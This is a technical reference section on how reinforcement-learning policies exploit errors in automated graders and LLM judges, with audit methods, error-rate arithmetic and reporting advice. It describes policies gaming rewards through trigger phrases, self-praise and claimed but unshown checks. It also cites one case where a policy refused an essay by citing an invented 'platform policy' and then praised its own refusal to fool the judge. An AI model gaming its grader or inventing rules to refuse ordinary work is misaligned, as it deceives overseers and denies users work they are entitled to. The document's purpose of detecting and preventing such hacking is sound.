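Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. Suppose one of four outputs is right. With a perfect grader, its advantage is +1.73 and that of each wrong output is −0.58. The conditional advantage is then +0.58 if the trigger appears in the right output and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in a wrong one.

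They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-token phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
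| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one is about twice as common. The rarer one had no visible effect because the policy learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase. The more common one made the policy repeat the prompt over and over without answering. The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus because the policy could use them and still get some sums right.

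Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical reason why frequency matters. In a simplified model of training, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The larger that share, the more strongly training pushes the policy to make such errors, unless the updates that favour correct work also discourage them.

Youden's J would not have predicted the collapse. When training began, the checker that accepted "reason step by" had no false negatives and an FPR of at most about 16%, so its J was at least about 0.84. The checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of only 0.5, yet the policy trained on it reached 87.4%.

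In practice, a policy learns habits, although the theory behind J treats it as if it chose between good and bad outputs. Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are right and another 10% are wrong but contain the trigger. If the checker accepts both groups and rejects everything else, its J is 0.875, and good outputs earn far more reward on average than bad ones. But outputs with the trigger are rewarded every time, while the rest are rewarded only 22% of the time. The trigger spreads because the policy can produce it every time, but can't always produce a right answer. Once the trigger appears in every output, the checker accepts everything and J is 0.

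The starting FPR can also rank two graders in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only answers above the right one or only answers below it. This lowered the initial FPR, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided range rewards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on its prior training and on how reliably the trigger works. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault had no effect. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and when it worked 50% of the time, the policies didn't learn to use it.

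### Unit tests with false positives that did little harm

Real false positives don't always have a trigger that a policy can reuse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 programming tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

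The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the stricter tests, it ended 0.20 points behind the other policy, with a 90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind. The extra reward therefore came from the leniency of the original tests, not greater skill, but training on those tests did little harm.

Zhang's figure of 8.82% for false positives is more likely a share of all programs than of rewarded programs, as the paper describes it. The figure almost equals the 8.37 points of extra reward, and Zhang elsewhere puts false positives at about 15% of rewarded programs. The first section of this reference followed the paper's description and treated the 8.82% as a false discovery rate.

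These errors were systematic, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Training sometimes pushed the policy towards them. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. But their share didn't grow over the 400 steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. The policy found no single trick that worked across tasks, and on the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

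Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether it matters if prompts share a false positive. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each, and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When all 64 had the same one, it averaged 16%, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

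This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. If the grader wrongly accepts 37 on one problem, training on the other problems teaches the model to avoid that answer, unless the grader wrongly accepts it on those too.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that all the problems shared left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered errors left it with 90.9%. The gap was 38 points at the higher learning rate. They suggest this could explain why leaky unit tests did so little harm, since the errors in those tests differ from task to task. Nobody has tested the idea on a real language model, and their model had only about 100,000 parameters.

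Zhang's result is also limited because the models were small, and a longer run might give a policy time to find a grader error it can exploit repeatedly. On the 47 held-out programming tasks with weak original tests, the policy trained on the stricter tests scored 1.6 points higher. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the other two model families didn't clearly show the same effect.

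A check that took little compute predicted where the false positives would appear, though not how much harm they would do. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On the 77 tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

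### Judges with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's score. One judge graded each output against a rubric, and the output received a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a particular feature in it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the output itself, and a particular layout. The researchers tested each feature on an instruction-following task and a health task, for eight settings in total, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the policy.

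The policy exploited six of the eight biases, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues dated the start to the step at which the bonus had visibly inflated the scores and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. To explain the timing, they computed an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. This is the odds that a successful output has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful outputs. The last column compares each policy with one trained without the bias, on a test of the same kind of task.

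| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | −4.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | −3.0 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | −6.0 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | −6.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | −11.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | −9.6 |

Features that often accompany good work spread early, because training reinforces them along with the good work. Self-praise was more common in bad outputs, so the policy took longer to adopt it, but it then did the most damage on both tasks. This fits the arithmetic results, where triggers linked to bad work took longer to spread when they were rare and did much more harm once they spread. Six runs are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

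The policy never exploited blessings on the instruction task or layout on the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that each feature was too rare in that task for the policy to discover. How hard a feature was to produce also affected how fast it spread. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. On the instruction task, the layout spread much more slowly than the other features after the policy discovered it.

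### Ranking false positives by how far they could spread

These experiments suggest a way to decide which false positives in a hybrid grader to fix first:

1. Collect the false positives that experts have confirmed, and group them by a feature they share, such as a phrase, a layout, a missing step or a kind of wrong claim.
2. Count how often the feature appears in all the policy's outputs, whether the grader accepts them or not. Call this share *f*.
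3. For outputs to the same prompt, subtract the average reward without the feature from the average reward with it. Call the average difference *d*.
4. Rank the groups by *f* × *d*.

The product f × d comes from a simple model in which the policy decides only whether to include the feature. If it does so with probability f = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), its average reward rises with *z* at the rate f(1 − f)d, which is close to f × d when the feature is rare. This rate measures how strongly training pushes the policy towards the feature. Step 3 has to compare answers to the same prompt because GRPO does. Otherwise, a feature that appears mainly in answers to easy prompts would seem to raise the reward even if it had no effect.

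Gupta and Joshi summarise the arithmetic experiments with a different product, frequency times the conditional advantage. The conditional advantage depends on a perfect grader's rewards, while *d* depends on the actual grader's. A developer needs both *f* × *d*, to estimate whether the feature will spread, and expert labels, to see what happens to quality if it does.

The gate in the running example has 90 false positives. Suppose that 60 of them name a single cause for a change in the data without ruling out others, and the other 30 claim a double-check without showing it. No report has both features, and all the reports answer similar prompts.

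| | Names a single cause | Claims an unshown check |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 60 | 30 |
| Reports with the feature (*f*) | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Accepted with the feature | 175/400 = 43.8% | 39/50 = 78.0% |
| Accepted without it | 257/600 = 42.8% | 393/950 = 41.4% |
| Extra reward (*d*) | 0.009 | 0.366 |
| f × d | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Sound with the feature | 135/400 = 33.8% | 10/50 = 20.0% |
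| Sound without it | 265/600 = 44.2% | 390/950 = 41.1% |

The smaller group ranks first by a wide margin. Reports that name a single cause receive almost the same reward as the others, so training should do little to make them more common. Reports that claim an unshown check receive a much higher reward, although only a fifth of them are sound. If every report made that claim and the gate's error rates stayed the same as on these 50, its FPR would be 75%, its FNR 10% and its J only 0.15. The developer could add a criterion that requires reports to show the result of any check they mention, and then repeat the calculation.

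The developer needs the experts only for the first step and the last two rows of the table. Everything else comes from the grader's own verdicts, so the developer can use many more outputs, which is important for common features. With 1,000 reports, the margin on the first group's extra reward is about ±6 points, enough to reverse the ranking. With 10,000, it is about ±2 points, and the second group is clearly ahead.

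The first step can't be automated with the training logs alone. Moya and colleagues prove that without outside information about correctness, the prompts, outputs and verdicts look identical whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. A log can show that a phrase is spreading, but not whether the reports containing it are bad.

The ranking is inferred from small experiments, and it misses triggers that the policy has never produced, because their *f* is zero. Constructed cases can cover some of these triggers. They should include outputs with no real answer, since Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned during training to produce such outputs, which their judge accepted.

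### Which error rate matters most

Researchers give several answers to this question, mostly because they have different kinds of error in mind.

One answer is to keep the false positive rate low, even if that raises the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi trace the advice to put precision first to Plesner and colleagues, whose experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two rates. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a model to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request. A program can work out exactly which facts determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

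One of Arunkumar and colleagues' flawed graders checked only that the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. The policy learned to cite nearly everything. Its score from this grader reached 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised quality to 0.87. To compare graders, they measured *selection error*, the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counted as half. For the same selection error, graders that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too strictly. In a second implementation, generous graders also did more damage, but the ratio could have been anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

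Rad and colleagues argue instead for maximising J. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, with independent errors, selection error is (1 − J)/2, so the two measures rank graders identically. Arunkumar and colleagues also consider the direction of the errors. J is the right guide when errors are random, apart from the effect of the base rate on J/σ. They cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that found random false negatives more harmful than random false positives on school-level maths problems. The base-rate effect may explain this result if the policy already solved most of the problems.

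The third answer is that the pattern of the errors matters more than either rate. Egashira and colleagues argue this from their arithmetic experiments, and Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in their survey.

| Advice | Who argues for it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the FPR low first | Plesner and colleagues; Arunkumar and colleagues | The policy can trigger the false positives, or most of its outputs are bad |
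| Keep the FNR low first | Mitsuhashi and colleagues' results | Errors are random and most outputs are good |
| Maximise J | Rad and colleagues | Errors are random, and J is positive on each prompt |
| Examine the pattern | Egashira and colleagues; Gupta and Joshi | The errors depend on something the policy can change |

In practice, a developer should start with the last answer, because the others assume that the developer already knows whether the errors are exploitable. A developer who only wanted to lower the gate's FPR would start with the 60 reports that name a single cause. Fixing those would cut the FPR from 15% to 5% and raise J from 0.705 to 0.805, but it would leave the trigger that training rewards most. After fixing the groups with a high f × d, the developer can use J/σ to compare graders on the errors that remain. If two graders are close, the stricter one is safer, because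 a policy can often learn to avoid false negatives, while false positives reduce its incentive to improve.

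## Measuring the grader again as training proceeds

The error rates a developer measures before training describe how the grader handles the untrained policy's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the error rates change too, even if the grader stays the same.

### Why error rates go out of date

As training proceeds, the errors that the grader rewards become more common. In the running example, the gate's FPR is 75% on unsound reports that claim a double-check they don't show and 10.7% on the others. If half of the unsound reports made that claim, the overall FPR would rise from 15% to 43%, even though the gate's FPR on each kind of report stayed the same.

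A policy's remaining mistakes may also become harder to spot as it improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison covers only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the rise isn't explained by the strong model failing only on harder problems. The weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

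The false discovery rate, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, can hide this change. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution, and 40% of the weak model's solutions and 80% of the strong model's are correct. If the judge's J drops from 0.68 on the weak model's solutions to 0.17 on the strong model's, its false discovery rate still falls from 32% to 17%, so the judge seems to have improved.

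The false discovery rate can also rise when the judge hasn't changed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* describes a run where a 4-billion-parameter judge replaced the unit tests. The policy's real score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. A falling share of correct outputs by itself lowers a judge's precision, so it is better to track the FPR and FNR at each checkpoint.

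Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, and their judges had less information than a grader with a reference answer has. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis that the errors of graders with reference answers grow as the policy improves. They do cite a direct measurement for a grader without references, which treated the most common answer in each group as correct. The accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

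An audit before training is still useful because it can predict which error a policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, fine-tuned a small model to occasionally produce known tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket, and then trained it with a judge as the only reward. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it, a product similar to f × d. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the trick with the highest product spread first, whereas the trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6.

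In four further runs, the policy had one common trick and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The common trick spread first every time, but in three of the four runs the rarer one had replaced it by step 300, which the product did not predict. GRPO rewards an output for scoring above its group's average. Once most outputs in a group use the common trick, only a trick that the judge accepts more often can score above the average.

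### Tracking a judge's errors through training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

They chose the two judges by comparing several candidates with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per subject. The published "FP%" and "FN%" are shares of all verdicts (see the first section), so the approximate FPR and FNR below are calculated using the untrained model's result in medicine, where it met criteria worth about 29% of the rubric weight.

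| Judge (medical questions) | Agreement | FP% | FN% | Approximate FPR | Approximate FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 52% | 3% |

On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini was probably more likely to reject a criterion that the answer met than to accept one that it didn't, although the published figures make it look lenient. On science questions it was lenient, with an FPR of roughly 28% and an FNR of roughly 15%.

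Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel's members and both training judges with expert labels, about 3,200 per subject. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails) between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel's members were no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, so when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the panel may be wrong. The test also doesn't show how well the panel grades a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge, because the answers came from GPT-4 models.

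### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Their *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·R / Σ w·N.

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt, and *w* is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

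| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical judge, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate is a false discovery rate, so it includes grading errors that have nothing to do with exploitation. By the figures in the previous table, about 31% of the criteria that the weak medical judge credited before training were wrongly credited, as were about 16% of those that the strong judge credited. The share of errors should be higher among newly credited criteria, because criteria that the policy meets every time never count as new. The weak judge's starting value of 39% and the strong judge's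 range of 15% to 21% therefore don't show that the policy had learned to exploit either judge. Developers can find the baseline for their own grader by having the untrained policy answer each prompt twice and calculating the rate between the two sets of answers.

The increase under the weak judge is much better evidence of exploitation, though the rate would also climb if the policy ran out of criteria it could learn to genuinely meet. An outside test on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, suggests that the harm was real. The weak-judge policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

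Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a single dissenting panel member is enough to clear a criterion. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. Compared with the experts' judgments, the unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 80, so many of the rejections could be wrong.

### What the judges got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

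- **Partial credit (36.0%):** the criterion asks for several things and the answer has only some of them.
- **Implied content (34.6%):** the answer never states the required point, but the judge infers it from context.
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** the answer covers the right topic, or a related idea, but doesn't make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests that a small audit early in training can show a developer which types of error to expect. Many of the partial-credit errors are easy to fix in a hybrid grader. The developer can split "states the dose and the main side effect" into two criteria, or have code count the items when a criterion requires at least three. However, the model that described the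 errors was also on the panel that had identified them.

### A diagnostic that needs no outside grader

Running three strong models on every criterion at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and drew ten answers per prompt. They calculated the probability the policy assigns to each answer with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

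In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop early.

The gap has limits as a stopping signal. A developer can recognise a peak only after a few more checkpoints. The measure also depends on the policy being able to follow the rubric when it sees it. The policy could do so here, since even the untrained model's answers got a panel score of about 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in view, compared with 0.25 without it. Because the rubric is the target, the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

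### When the criteria are at fault

In the medical run with the strong judge, panel judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

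Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics are weighted. About 90% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the drop was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one.

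The disagreement may be this large partly because the prompt for the judges without a rubric included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. Doctors could settle how much worse the trained model had become by comparing the two answers without seeing either prompt.

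### When the policy fools the reference model

The panel is useful only if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the panel's errors as well as the grader's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated gpt-oss-120b as the correct judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies' outputs.

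When the small judge scored without reasoning first, its scores rose while those from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, so a developer who checked the policy with gpt-oss-120b would have caught the problem. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, and the one from gpt-oss-120b climbed sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers had to read the outputs to discover that the higher scores did not reflect better responses. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing an invented "platform policy" against writing essays. It then added a marker for the end of the response and a note praising the refusal. The same strategy appeared consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

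Adding rules against this trick to the prompt for gpt-oss-120b didn't help. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89.6% of creative-writing prompts. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies that started from two other models did less well. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so they may have weaknesses in common that a panel of judges from several companies would not share.

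Agreement on a fixed test set did not reveal the problem in advance. A judge that scored without reasoning had an alpha of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, and the small reasoning judge behind the refusals had 0.86. It seems to matter that Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they left out that step, the policies fooled only the judge they were trained against. The small judges may have learned the large model's blind spots along with its skill. Developers should avoid testing a judge against the model whose output it was trained on.

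Experts should read some outputs at every audit, including outputs that both the grader and the reference model accepted. A few outputs are usually enough to find a common trick. If half of the policy's outputs contain it, a reader of ten random outputs will miss it about once in 1,000 audits. Rarer tricks take more reading. If 10% of the outputs contain a trick, a reader of 60 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times.

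### An audit schedule

The following schedule suits a hybrid grader like the one in the running example:

1. **Before training**, estimate the error rates from a stratified sample, rank the false positives by f × d, and write down the stopping rules.
2. **Every 10 to 25 steps**, use programs and models to look for changes. Count how often known triggers appear, compare the training reward with a reference model's score, and track the length of the outputs.
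3. **At fixed checkpoints**, have the policy write a new output for each of the same held-out prompts. Run both the checker and the judge on every output, even if one verdict settles the result.
4. **Sample for expert review** from the newly accepted outputs, the outputs that the grader accepted both times, and the rejected ones. Mix them together so that the experts can't guess the grader's verdict.
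5. **Attribute each false positive** to the checker, the judge or the criteria, and apply the stopping rules.

Newly accepted outputs should get the most labels because they show what training is currently reinforcing. Estimating the FPR and FNR also requires labels from the other groups.

The held-out prompts should include hard ones. Lyu and colleagues saw the policy exploit the judge only on problems that it rarely solved, and this happened in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs on hard and easy problems. When honest answers rarely succeed, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded output in its group, so it gets a large advantage.

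Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest when to hold the first audit. Each trick that spread was rewarded 234 to 804 times before it visibly took off. In the running example, 30 of every 1,000 reports are unsound, claim an unshown check and pass the gate. With 256 outputs per step, such reports would earn about 7.7 rewards per step. The claim could therefore take off after 30 to 105 steps, or sooner, because the rate rises as the claim spreads. An audit at step 50 would be reasonable, and one at step 500 would probably be too late. The reward counts come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, so they are only a rough guide.

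### A worked checkpoint

Suppose the developer audits the gate at step 50. The policy writes a new report for each of the 1,000 original tasks, and the gate accepts 632, compared with 432 before training. Experts label 300 reports.

| Group | Reports | Labelled | Unsound | Estimated unsound in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly accepted | 240 | 120 | 48 | 96 |
| Accepted both times | 392 | 100 | 20 | 78.4 |
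| Rejected now | 368 | 80 | 76 | 349.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 144 | 524 |

The gate accepts an estimated 174.4 of the 524 unsound reports and rejects 18.4 of the 476 sound ones. The intervals below use the variance method for stratified samples.

| | Before training | Step 50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the gate accepts | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| Reports that are sound | 40% | 47.6% (44% to 51%) |
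| FPR | 15% | 33% (29% to 37%) |
| FNR | 14.5% | 4% (1% to 7%) |
| Youden's J | 0.705 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |

The policy has improved by about 8 points, less than the 20 that the gate's acceptance rate suggests. The FNR has fallen because the policy has learned to avoid the gate's wrong rejections. The FPR has more than doubled.

Next, the developer sorts the 48 unsound reports among the newly accepted ones. The sorting requires no extra reading because the experts labelled the number, the format and each of the judge's criteria separately.

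| What the experts found | Reports in sample | At fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or format | 4 | Checker | Fix the code or the reference answer |
| Fails a criterion that the judge passed | 30 | Judge | Change the prompt or model, or split the criterion |
| Both of these | 2 | Checker and judge | Either repair would have stopped the report |
| Meets every criterion but is still unsound | 12 | Criteria | Write a new criterion |

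The judge caused 32 of the 48 errors, and in 21 of those 32 the report claims a double-check without showing it. Another 12 errors come from the criteria, so even a perfect checker and judge would have accepted those reports.

The developer had set four stopping rules before training:

- **Quality:** pause if the experts' estimate of the share of sound reports falls, or stays flat for two audits while the gate accepts more. The share is rising, so this rule doesn't apply.
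- **J:** pause if the lower end of its interval is below 0.5. It is 0.57, so training could continue.
- **New errors:** pause if the share of newly accepted reports that are unsound is clearly above the baseline. Suppose two sets of reports from the untrained policy gave a baseline of 28%. The share is now 40%, with an interval of 34% to 46%, so the developer should pause.
- **Spreading features:** pause if any feature of the outputs becomes at least 5 points more common than at the start, on two checks in a row. This adapts the threshold that Lyu and colleagues used to date the start of exploitation. If unshown checks went from 5% of reports to 12% at step 40 and 15% at step 50, this rule also applies.

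These thresholds are examples, and no study has established the right values. The main reason to set them in advance is that a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad audit.

If the developer repairs the judge so that it rejects the 21 reports and nothing else, 27 of the remaining 99 newly accepted reports in the sample (27%) are unsound, which is close to the baseline. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it uses the same reports that guided the repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched the human labels on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39 (41%).

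Resuming from a checkpoint before the claim spread is also safer than continuing from step 50. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy kept producing the trigger even though a perfect grader regularly alternated with the faulty one. A repaired judge may also have other weaknesses. In another study they cite, researchers trained judges to reject tricks found by a search, but a fresh search found new tricks that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The repaired gate therefore needs its own audit. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same labelled reports, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the grader for a change in the FPR between checkpoints.

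### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on their survey of 58 studies. The following parts apply to a hybrid grader.

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Model and software versions, settings, how much the judge grades per request, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J and its interval, for outputs that the policy wrote when training began and when it finished; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks on the judge; how often a response was invalid |
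| Training | A trusted score next to the training reward, for the best and the final checkpoint, with the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models, comparisons with random and format-only rewards, and benchmarks released after the model's training data ends |
| Data | How the team checked the reference answers, and the released verdicts and code |

Measuring only at the start and end can miss important changes. The weak-judge medical policy did best in the middle of training, and the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b changed abruptly after hundreds of steps. A developer should therefore report the error rates at every audited checkpoint and mark any point where the grader changed.

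A hybrid grader also needs separate rates for the checker, the judge and the combination, because the combined rate doesn't show which part to repair. False positives need to be attributed to their sources for the same reason. In the worked checkpoint, the FPR of 33% alone doesn't show that a quarter of the new errors can't be fixed by better verdicts.

The protocol doesn't specify who should provide the trusted score. A developer should state whether it came from experts or from models, how often the experts agreed with each other, and whether the judge had learned from any of those models. It also helps to publish each sampled group's size and number of labels, because without weights, the raw labels in the example would give an FPR of 47% (68 of 144).
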